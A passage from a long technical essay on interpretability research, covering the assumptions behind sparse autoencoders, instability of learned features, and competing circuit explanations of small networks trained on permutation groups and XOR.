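In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what several designs assume about how concepts are arranged in activation space. For each design, they identified the region of activation space where a single latent can be active. They reasoned that the latent can match a concept only if the concept's examples fill a region of that shape. "ReLU" in the table is the plain design described above.

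| Design | Where one latent can be active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | In a union of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |

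They first tested this on artificial two-dimensional data, where each concept was a cluster of points. A straight line could separate some clusters from the rest, but not others. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 when the latent is active on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster, but never above 0.5 on one that no straight line could isolate.

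In a second experiment, five concepts occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, and it could account for 80 per cent of a concept's variance only when that number exceeded the concept's dimension. A researcher who set the number at 16 would get good latents for the 6- and 14-dimensional concepts and poor ones for the rest. Someone who didn't already know the concepts could not tell from the output which latents were good.

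Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned landmark points. Its best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. It also did best on parts of speech in a small language model and on ten image classes in a vision model. But SpaDE also assumes something, that concepts lie some distance apart, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that it is best in general. They scored every design against concepts they had supplied, such as "noun", so their results show convincingly that a design can miss a concept humans already have. The results are weaker evidence about which design comes closest to the network's own variables, which may not correspond to parts of speech.

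Requiring several latents to be active together helps only with concepts whose examples form certain shapes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a group of ReLU latents can exactly pick out a concept only if no example of anything else lies between the concept's own examples. If one concept's examples form a ring around another's, for instance, a few flat boundaries can enclose the middle concept, but no set of them can enclose the ring without also enclosing the middle.

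*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts the assumption that a concept is a direction with the alternative that it is a point. In language models, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a circle. An interpreter who looks for directions would describe the circle by a few directions that span its plane. One who looks for points would choose points around the circle and describe each activation as a blend of the nearby ones. Both descriptions can be accurate, but only the second is likely to include a concept that the interpreter would label "Tuesday".

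### Assumptions about time

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an activation for each. The training objective for a sparse autoencoder is a sum over these tokens, and no term in it connects one token with the next.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, made the resulting assumption explicit by rewriting the objective as a statement of probability. Minimising a sum of penalties is equivalent to finding the most probable latents under a prior that is a product with one factor per token:

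*P*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ) ∝ exp(−λ*R*(*z*₁)) × … × exp(−λ*R*(*z*ₜ)),

where *zₜ* is now the whole list of latents at token *t* and *R* is the sparsity penalty. In a product like this, the latents at one token carry no information about the latents at another. The factors are also all alike, so the prior expects the same number of active latents at the first word of a story as at the five-hundredth.

They then measured activations in two language models and found neither pattern. The activations occupied steadily more dimensions as the text went on. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the next activation.

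Some sparse autoencoders may still get language right, because the data can lead an autoencoder to activate the same latent on successive tokens even though a prior of independence gives it no credit for doing so. The proof about the sparsity limit is more damaging. It shows that if activations vary in at least as many dimensions as the number of latents the limit allows, an accurate autoencoder must sometimes use different sets of latents for activations that lie very close together. An interpreter would then see two unrelated lists of features where the network's activations had changed slightly and smoothly.

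Lubana and colleagues propose a method that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and assumes independence only for the new part. They report that the predictable part correctly tracks sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "the old man the boat", and reveals the boundaries between events in a story. They measured activations first and chose the assumption afterwards, which is probably the best anyone can do given Locatello's proof.

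### Different seeds, different features

Researchers can also hold the autoencoder's design fixed and vary only the random seed, which sets its starting weights. The seed should not matter, because it has nothing to do with the network under study. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed.

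They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that adds it back were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each, trained from different seeds on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent.

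How much autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree depends on their design and training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported training runs that were robust to a change of seed, and other work on GPT-2 found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. Paulo and Belrose point out that these earlier autoencoders were smaller and used the sum-of-absolute-values penalty. In their own experiments, they also found more agreement with that penalty than with TopK. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. They conclude that an autoencoder divides up activation space in a useful way but does not list the features the network truly uses.

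Later work qualifies that conclusion somewhat. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on a layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the probability that another run would contain a similar direction, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, and most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The smaller dictionary and different model may explain some of the gap between this figure and the 42 per cent on Pythia.

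They then removed latents to see which ones mattered. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often. Removing the unstable latents barely affected how well the autoencoder reproduced activations or how well GPT-2 predicted the next word. Removing a quarter as many stable latents worsened both much more.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in each run. As with the round cloud, two runs can find the same plane but different axes within it. To confirm that this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with known features confined to a small region. The autoencoders found the region but not the features.

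An interpreter could therefore report the region without committing to particular axes. But agreement between runs is evidence only that a result doesn't depend on the seed. All 96 autoencoders represent features as directions and allow at most 64 to be active at once, so a mistake due to either assumption could appear in all of them.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the number of latents has a more systematic effect. Researchers noticed early on that a latent in a small autoencoder often splits into several more specific ones in a larger autoencoder. For example, a latent for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. If splitting only added detail, an interpreter could choose the size of the autoencoder according to how much detail they needed.

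Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders do more than split the features of smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on a layer of GPT-2 and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Some latents made the smaller autoencoder more accurate, so they carried information it had missed. Others duplicated information it already had and improved accuracy only when they replaced similar latents. Some of these resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once, as if the larger one had combined features instead of splitting them.

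Their example of coloured shapes shows why that can happen. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes by six perpendicular directions, each of length 1. With a dictionary of those six, a blue square needs two latents with a value of 1 each, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary of nine latents could have one for each combination. Its "blue square" direction also has length 1, so a single latent with a value of 1.41 reproduces the activation, and the penalty is proportional to only 1.41. The sparsity penalty recovered the right axes for the point (2, 0), but here it favours nine combinations over the six variables the network uses.

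To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the first one's dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. A latent for Einstein decomposed into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This shows that latents from a large dictionary can be divisible, but not that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Like the first autoencoder, the meta-SAE is trained to represent its inputs as sparse sums, whether or not the network uses the parts. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

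The sparsity preference can also cause a latent whose meaning seems clear to stay inactive on some inputs that fit that meaning, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption*. They used four artificial features in perpendicular directions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only when the first did, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The first latent became active only when the first feature occurred without the second, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of both features. The second latent could then represent both features when they occurred together, so one latent was active instead of two, the same saving as for the blue square.

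They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google DeepMind. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A different latent, for forms of the word "short", activated instead. Its direction contained a starts-with-S component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active. Removing this latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", while removing only the rest of its direction, without the starts-with-S component, had little effect. So the model represented and used the initial S through the "short" latent rather than the one labeled as detecting it.

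Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released. None of the first-letter latents did as well as an ordinary probe. They also used the probe to discover the gaps. They could tell that a latent was wrong about "short" because they had supplied the concept of starting with S and a list of words that qualify. No such list would exist for a latent whose concept nobody had thought of. Methods that need a human list are therefore still useful for checking the methods that work without one.

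### From latents to labels

A latent still has to be labeled. Researchers, or increasingly language models working for them, usually choose the label as the scan team did, from the inputs that activate the latent most strongly. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in BERT, an early language model. For individual neurons, they found the sentences in each of several text collections that caused the strongest activation. The sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but those from another often had a different, equally obvious theme for the same neuron. The same was true of directions that combined several neurons.

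They traced the problem partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the texts, since any ordinary collection contains only a narrow range of the sentences that English allows. Someone who had read only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label. BERT is now very old, and sparse autoencoders were meant to replace single neurons, but researchers still label features from their top examples.

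Researchers often test a label by asking a language model to use it to predict which texts will activate the latent. A good score shows that the label describes the latent's behaviour on those texts, but not that another autoencoder would contain the same latent. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, yet the closest latent in the autoencoder trained with the other seed was almost perpendicular to it. Researchers have even obtained plausible labels from networks with random weights.

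Labels still provide some evidence, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the labels of unstable latents refer to fragments of words far more often than those of stable latents, which more often concern phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88 per cent of the time from the text of their labels alone.

When a latent responds to two apparently unrelated things, researchers call it polysemantic and usually regard this as a defect. Zhang and colleagues argue that this judgement depends on the reader's vocabulary. They treat a concept as a set of examples, so a latent that is active on tigers and cars corresponds to a concept like any other, except that it has no English name. This is a useful correction, but the definition is too broad, because any collection of inputs is a set, including one produced by a badly trained autoencoder. Showing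 that the network has a tigers-and-cars concept would require evidence that it treats the two alike in some later step.

### The theory of atomic features

The evidence so far suggests that an autoencoder's latents depend heavily on the researcher's choices. The main reply is that they need not, if the network really does represent features sparsely. Locatello's proof leaves open whether data can determine the variables under suitable assumptions, and mathematicians have known for some time that a sparse dictionary can be recovered under certain conditions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, note that the classical results typically assume that features occur independently and that their directions overlap little.

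*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a stronger theorem. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions, called atoms, from a list of *M*. The atoms must be distinct enough for the activation to determine which ones are present, and every combination of *K* atoms must occur, in freely varying strengths. Under these conditions, any dictionary that describes the activations exactly is either the same list, possibly in a different order, or less economical. In particular, a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many directions for one activation.

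The condition that strengths vary freely rules out the nine coloured shapes. If blue and square always have strength 1 when they occur, one "blue square" latent can replace them. If blue can have strength 0.5 while square has strength 1, that latent no longer fits, because it always supplies the two in equal amounts. Whether sparsity leads an interpreter to six features or nine therefore depends on how the network uses them, and the activations contain evidence about that.

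Researchers do not have to know *M* in advance, because Peng and colleagues also proved that a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common atoms, if it is trained well enough and with a suitable limit on sparsity. An atom is recovered if it occurs more often than a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary. They therefore predicted that many features in a small dictionary would reappear in every larger one, that dictionaries trained on different texts would share features, and that a large enough dictionary would contain both general features and their specific varieties.

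They tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

- About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was never above 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent.
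- For word beginnings, places and biological species, latents matched the known categories best in the two largest sizes. In one case, a latent for words beginning with "a" became unreliable in medium-sized dictionaries, as in absorption, and recovered in larger ones.

The third result is the most interesting because it goes against the usual view that general features break up permanently as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues also found that the temporary loss disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more latents per text. Too strict a sparsity limit seems to have caused the splitting, at least in this case.

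The first two results are harder to interpret. The theory predicts that "many" features will match, but not how many, because nobody knows the constant or how common the atoms are. A match rate of 70 per cent fits the theory, but 40 per cent might too. Dictionaries can also agree because they share an assumption, though the comparison with principal component analysis shows that using the same method twice does not guarantee agreement. The seed experiments give mixed evidence. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which seems to count against atoms. But they and Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the most frequently active latents tend to be the ones that reappear, as the theory would suggest.

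Embedding models may also be an easy case because they produce one list of numbers per text, so the growth that Lubana and colleagues measured from token to token does not arise. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of ordinary language models next. They have shown that someone can state the assumption behind sparse autoencoders exactly, derive consequences from it and test them. An interpreter who assumes atomic features is in this respect in the same position as Millikan, who assumed units of charge.

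### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if the atomic theory is right about language models, a list of atoms might not explain what a model does. Treating the list as an explanation requires a further claim, the strong feature hypothesis, which is that a network computes entirely with features that are directions and that a person can understand each feature on its own. Few researchers defend this hypothesis explicitly, but anyone who hopes to make a network safe by listing all its features and checking each one has to assume something close to it.

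The evidence supports the claim that networks represent many things as directions. Researchers have found a great many such directions, and intervening on them changes behaviour in the expected way. But this evidence falls well short of showing that networks represent everything this way.

One difficulty is that there may be no natural set of simple concepts for the features to match. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is a combination of breeds or "greyhound" is a combination of "dog" and something else. Another difficulty is that a feature may have a clear function inside the network but no meaning outside it. Many computer programs contain a counter that records how often a step has run. If a network had such a counter, an interpreter who looked at the texts that activated it would probably find no common theme and discard it as uninterpretable. To understand it, they would need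 to know what the network was counting and why.

Labelling a feature can also leave a model's ability unexplained. Suppose someone asks how a model recognises Arabic and is told that it has an Arabic feature. The feature might respond to Arabic letters or to grammar, which would be very different abilities. Explaining how the model recognises Arabic requires knowing how it computes the feature, which a list of features doesn't show.

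Finally, a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against colleagues who thought that every piece of knowledge must be written down somewhere in the mind. For example, AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may prefer one move to another because its search found that the move leads to better positions much later in the game. An interpreter could find features in the network for the strength of a position, but no feature would contain the reason for the choice, so they would have to describe the search to explain it.

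## Explanations by circuits: one network, several algorithms

Interpreters describe circuits to explain how a network computes its features and how it then uses them. Different teams can describe the same kind of circuit very differently. The best-documented dispute is about small networks that learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed number of objects.

### Two accounts of the same task

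There are six ways to shuffle three cups in a row, counting the shuffle that leaves every cup in place. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and for every shuffle there is one that undoes it. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. The network receives two shuffles, *x* and *y*, and must identify the single shuffle *xy* that has the same effect as doing *y* and then *x*. Most of the experiments used five objects, which can be shuffled in 120 ways, giving 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles.

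Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory, which assigns each member of a group a matrix, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If the three places for the cups are the corners of an equilateral triangle, swapping two cups reflects the triangle, and moving every cup to the next corner rotates it by 120 degrees. Each shuffle therefore has a 2×2 matrix. Another representation gives each shuffle a single number, its sign, which is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller ones.

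Write *M*(*x*) for the matrix of *x*. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does the following:

1. It converts *x* and *y* into *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*).
2. It multiplies these in its hidden layer to get *M*(*xy*).
3. It scores each possible answer *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *M*(*xy*) times the inverse of *M*(*z*).

If *z* is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the triangle, the right answer scores 2, an answer off by a swap scores 0, and an answer off by a rotation scores −1.

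Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same kind of network and found a different algorithm. They sort shuffles by where each one moves a particular cup. For the cup in place 1, two of the six shuffles leave it there, two move it to place 2, and two move it to place 3. The first pair is a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one, and the three pairs are its cosets.

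A hidden unit can use cosets to check, for example, whether *xy* moves the cup in place 1 to place 3. Say that *y* moves this cup to place *p*, and that *x* moves whatever is in place *q* to place 3. The answer is yes exactly when *p* and *q* are the same. The unit adds one number for *p* and another for *q*:

| Place | Number if this is *p* | Number if this is *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
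| 3 | −1 | 1 |

The sum is 0 exactly when the places match. The unit also outputs 0 for negative sums, so it misses the mismatches that produce them, but a second unit with the signs reversed catches those. Units *a* and *b* in the radiologists' network split the mismatches between them in the same way. When either unit is active, the network lowers the score of every answer that moves the first cup to place 3. After it has done this for all nine combinations of starting place and final place, only the right answer still has its full score.

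### Where the accounts conflict

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence that representations matter. In their main network, trained on five objects, nearly all of the weights that encode the inputs were accounted for by two representations: the sign and the standard representation, which is the five-object counterpart of the triangle. Traces from these two explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's 120 output scores. When they removed the part of the hidden layer corresponding to the standard matrix of *xy*, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

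Stander and colleagues replied that most of this evidence fits cosets equally well. In the cups example, *xy* and *z* agree on the positions of 3 cups if *z* is right, 1 if it is wrong by a swap, and 0 if it is wrong by a rotation. The trace is always this count minus one, so scores that look like the traces of matrix products could come from units that check positions one at a time.

The two accounts conflict about what the hidden layer computes. Chughtai and colleagues said that it multiplies matrices, and they recovered *M*(*xy*) from its activations almost exactly. But *M*(*xy*) contains the same information as the answer, so finding it shows that the layer has combined *x* and *y*, but not how. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They found instead that most hidden units were nearly constant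 on each coset of some subgroup, which the matrix account does not predict.

They also ran an experiment based on the coset account. If a unit detects mismatches, its cut-off at zero is a handicap, and replacing the cut-off with the absolute value should help. They made this change in 128 trained networks. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, and the average loss fell from about 2 millionths to less than 1 trillionth.

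The vocabulary of subgroups also doesn't translate neatly into the vocabulary of representations. The group of permutations of five objects has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. Stander and colleagues found circuits built on the same subgroup that used different representations in different runs. On the matrix account, these are different circuits, although they behave identically.

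### What the third account added

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two explanations. (Louis Jaburi later wrote the argument for theory-ladenness with Ayonrinde.) They noticed that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, a fact both earlier teams had missed. In the triangle, these vectors are the three corners, since every shuffle's matrix moves corners onto corners. Suppose a hidden unit measures how far along some line a particular corner ends up. Its value is then a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Because that value depends only on where the corner goes, it is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

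Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when both earlier descriptions hold. Neither description is enough alone. In the table above, 3, 2, 1 and −3, −2, −1 would also be constant on cosets and would cancel just as well as the numbers shown, but they include a constant part that belongs to a different representation. The trained networks have no such part, and the coset account doesn't explain why. Conversely, the trace of *M*(*x*) is built from matrix entries but is not constant on cosets. It is 2 for the shuffle that moves nothing and 0 for the one that swaps the second and third cups, although both leave the first cup in place.

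They then worked out how the units combine. For the triangle, their formula for the score of an answer *z* amounts to

score(*z*) = −Σ *w*(*p*, *q*) × (*p* · *Nq*),

where *p* and *q* now stand for corners, the sum runs over all pairs of them, and *N* is the matrix for undoing *y*, then doing *z*, then undoing *x*. The weights *w* are never negative, and they are zero when *p* and *q* are the same corner. If *z* is right, *N* moves nothing, and the product *p* · *Nq* is −½ for every pair of different corners. If *z* is wrong, *N* moves at least one corner onto another, where the product is 1, and *z* loses points. This account keeps the matrices but needs no separate step in which the network multiplies *M*(*x*) by *M*(*y*).

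It also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, who had found over 50 training runs that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has 5 members, while the smallest set for the other has 10. A circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors, so the standard representation takes at least 25 units and the other at least 100. Across all the representations, networks learned a representation more often the smaller its smallest set of vectors was.

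To test the explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues turned them into computer programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network. Each program constructs the idealised network that an explanation describes and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong one. It also calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this limit, the real network must be right. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because a false explanation only makes the limit larger. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than running the network on all 14,400 pairs.

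They trained 100 networks on five objects. Running every pair through a network took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program based on their own account took 0.75 seconds. Their program guaranteed nearly 100 per cent accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it leaves the multiplication step unexplained.

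The failure of the coset program is weak evidence against cosets. Stander and colleagues had not stated their account precisely enough for a proof, so Wu and colleagues filled the gaps with worst-case assumptions, some of which they acknowledge may have been too harsh. The earlier interventions are also only weak evidence for cosets, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction.

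For many of the networks without a guarantee, they found specific ways the units departed from their account, such as missing pairs of vectors. Yet all 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions of single units, so two networks can have the same kind of units and still combine them differently.

This progress required both a new concept and new evidence. Every team had access to all the weights, so the first two already had the data they needed to find the sets of vectors. But someone had to ask what the matrices do to such a set. The concept alone would not have shown that the explanation works for only about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues learned this when they tried to prove guarantees and failed. The dispute remains unresolved, though it is closer to a settlement than it was in 2023.

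Researchers still describe these networks in terms of both representations and cosets. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses representations to describe the learned algorithm, and lists predicting which ones a network will learn as an open problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the coset description, in an approximate form, to networks that perform modular addition.

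Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used representations to make a prediction before training. Networks on this task memorise their training examples early but start to answer new questions correctly only after a median of 64,050 steps. Jeong and colleagues calculated a 16-dimensional subspace from the multiplication table and confined the network's input weights to it, which cut the median to 150 steps. Coset directions that covered only part of this subspace never worked, but the full coset construction worked just as fast, so it seems to help for the same reason. They also found that two subspaces should have worked equally well, but networks trained without the restriction always ended up using the same one, and they could not explain why. The difference between 25 and 100 units is an obvious candidate explanation.

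### Counting the circuits that pass

The rival explanations in the permutation dispute arose because different people studied the networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rivals deliberately in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether interpretability is identifiable, meaning whether its usual tests would leave only one explanation of a given behaviour, and chose networks small enough to check every candidate.

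Their main network computes XOR, the same function as the radiologists' network, but has two hidden layers of three units each, more than the task needs.

Méloux and colleagues distinguished two strategies. In the one they call where-then-what, an interpreter first finds a circuit that gives the right answers when the rest of the network is deleted, and then works out what the circuit's units do. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted a label if it was consistent with the unit's activations and the labels of the units before it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 acceptable sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

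One unit can get several labels, depending on which of its values the interpreter counts as "on". Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

In the other strategy, what-then-where, the interpreter starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The interpreter tests for success using the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm is a simplified description of a network if interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

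- **The high-level algorithm.** It has two intermediate variables, "only the first radiologist reports a tumour" and "only the second does". It flags a disagreement if either is true.
- **The mapping.** The first variable is true when *a* is 1, and the second is true when *b* is 1. The algorithm's flag corresponds to any output *y* above 0.
- **The interchange intervention.** Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record *a*. Then run it on the base, but replace *a* with the recorded value. Do the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm.
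- **The accuracy.** This is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

For example, let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 0). On the source, *a* is 1. Putting this value into the run on the base changes *y* from 0 to 1. In the algorithm, making the first variable true also raises the flag, so the network and the algorithm agree. They agree in all 16 combinations of the four possible bases and four possible sources.

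The test can also reject an algorithm, such as one that stores the first radiologist's vote in *a* and then compares it with the second vote. This algorithm gives the right answer for every ordinary input. But when the source is (1, 1), the stored vote should be 1, whereas *a* is 0. The network and this algorithm agree on only 9 of the 16 combinations.

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR as explanations of their trained network. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different places. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one matching place, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but did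 not remove the problem of having more than one.

These networks are tiny, and nobody can search a language model exhaustively. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They say anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large models should explain why, which seems fair.

But the totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they simplify the network in the same way but either propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A network with spare units may well do the same calculation twice. Two explanations that each describe one copy are then both correct, provided that neither rules out the other copy. Some of the labels differ only as the OR and AND labels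 do. The totals are strong evidence that the tests do not single out one explanation, but they don't measure how many of the explanations contradict one another.

Méloux and colleagues consider accepting that several explanations can fit the same network. If an explanation lets someone predict and control the network, they say, it may not matter that others would do as well. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected in a separate dispute that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues gave a similar reply, in part, that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls behaviour. This is a good defence for someone who wants to steer a model, but a worse one for someone who wants to know how the model will behave when nobody is intervening.

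### Mappings that can match anything

In the radiologists' network, each variable of the algorithm corresponded to one unit. Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers usually rewrite a layer's activations first, as part of the mapping. They swap one of the rewritten numbers between the two runs, reverse the rewriting, and let the network continue. In most work the rewriting is linear, like the change from *a* and *b* to their sum and difference, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be.

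Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rewriting can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that does the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
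- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated rewriting can act as a lookup table. Since every input produces different activations, the rewriting can identify the input, calculate any variable the algorithm needs, and store it as one of the new numbers. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer. The proof doesn't apply to the radiologists' network because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce the activation (0, 0), so no rewriting can recover the first vote. Large language models have no such obvious exemption, and Sutter and colleagues argue that transformers, the usual kind of language model, almost certainly produce different activations for every input before training.

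They also trained mappings, because a proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second friend named. They tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

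With a complicated non-linear mapping, the match was close to perfect even for untrained models with random weights. A near-perfect match was also possible for the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. An interpreter who looked only at the interchange accuracy would have concluded that an untrained model tracks who gave the mango to whom. The mapping must have supplied that ability, because the model did not have it.

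In a simpler task, a small network saw two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. Linear mappings matched the natural algorithms well in the early layers and much less well in the last one, and an interpreter might have inferred from this difference where the network did each step. But non-linear mappings matched them almost perfectly at every layer. One algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50 per cent with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear mappings were still too simple for it.

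### Restricting the mapping

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Most algorithms fail to match the network if the mapping must leave the units as they are, and an algorithm can still fail if the mapping must be linear. But each restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information: the first that variables sit in separate units, and the second that they lie along directions, which is also assumed when using sparse autoencoders. A match found with linear mappings therefore can't by itself be evidence that the network stores information linearly.

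Researchers can justify restricting explanations to information stored along directions. Each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can use information stored along a direction immediately. It may not be able to use information that takes a long calculation to extract. Evidence that networks represent many things as directions also supports the restriction.

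Researchers can also test a mapping on an untrained model. If the mapping finds the algorithm there, it is too powerful. As the largest Pythia model was trained, the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, while the most complicated mapping was near perfect from the beginning. Another test uses new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a variable that the model uses for any name.

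Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings because of the pattern over training, but they say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear mappings sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that these mappings, too, had learned part of the task. A linear mapping can also miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, so a failed match doesn't show that the algorithm is absent. Researchers had a similar debate about how powerful a probe should be and never agreed on an answer.

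These problems concern a particular assumption, and they don't make all mappings equally good. A skeptic can check a mapping if the interpreter reports its type, its accuracy on an untrained model and its accuracy on new inputs, but not if the interpreter reports only a high interchange accuracy.

### Real conflicts and differences of vocabulary

Two explanations can use different words, or different levels of detail, without contradicting each other. For example, two algorithms explain the radiologists' network: the one with two variables, and a shorter one with a single variable, "the votes differ", which corresponds to the sum of *a* and *b*. Both pass every interchange test. They are compatible because the votes differ exactly when only one radiologist reports a tumour, and the shorter algorithm leaves out which radiologist it was.

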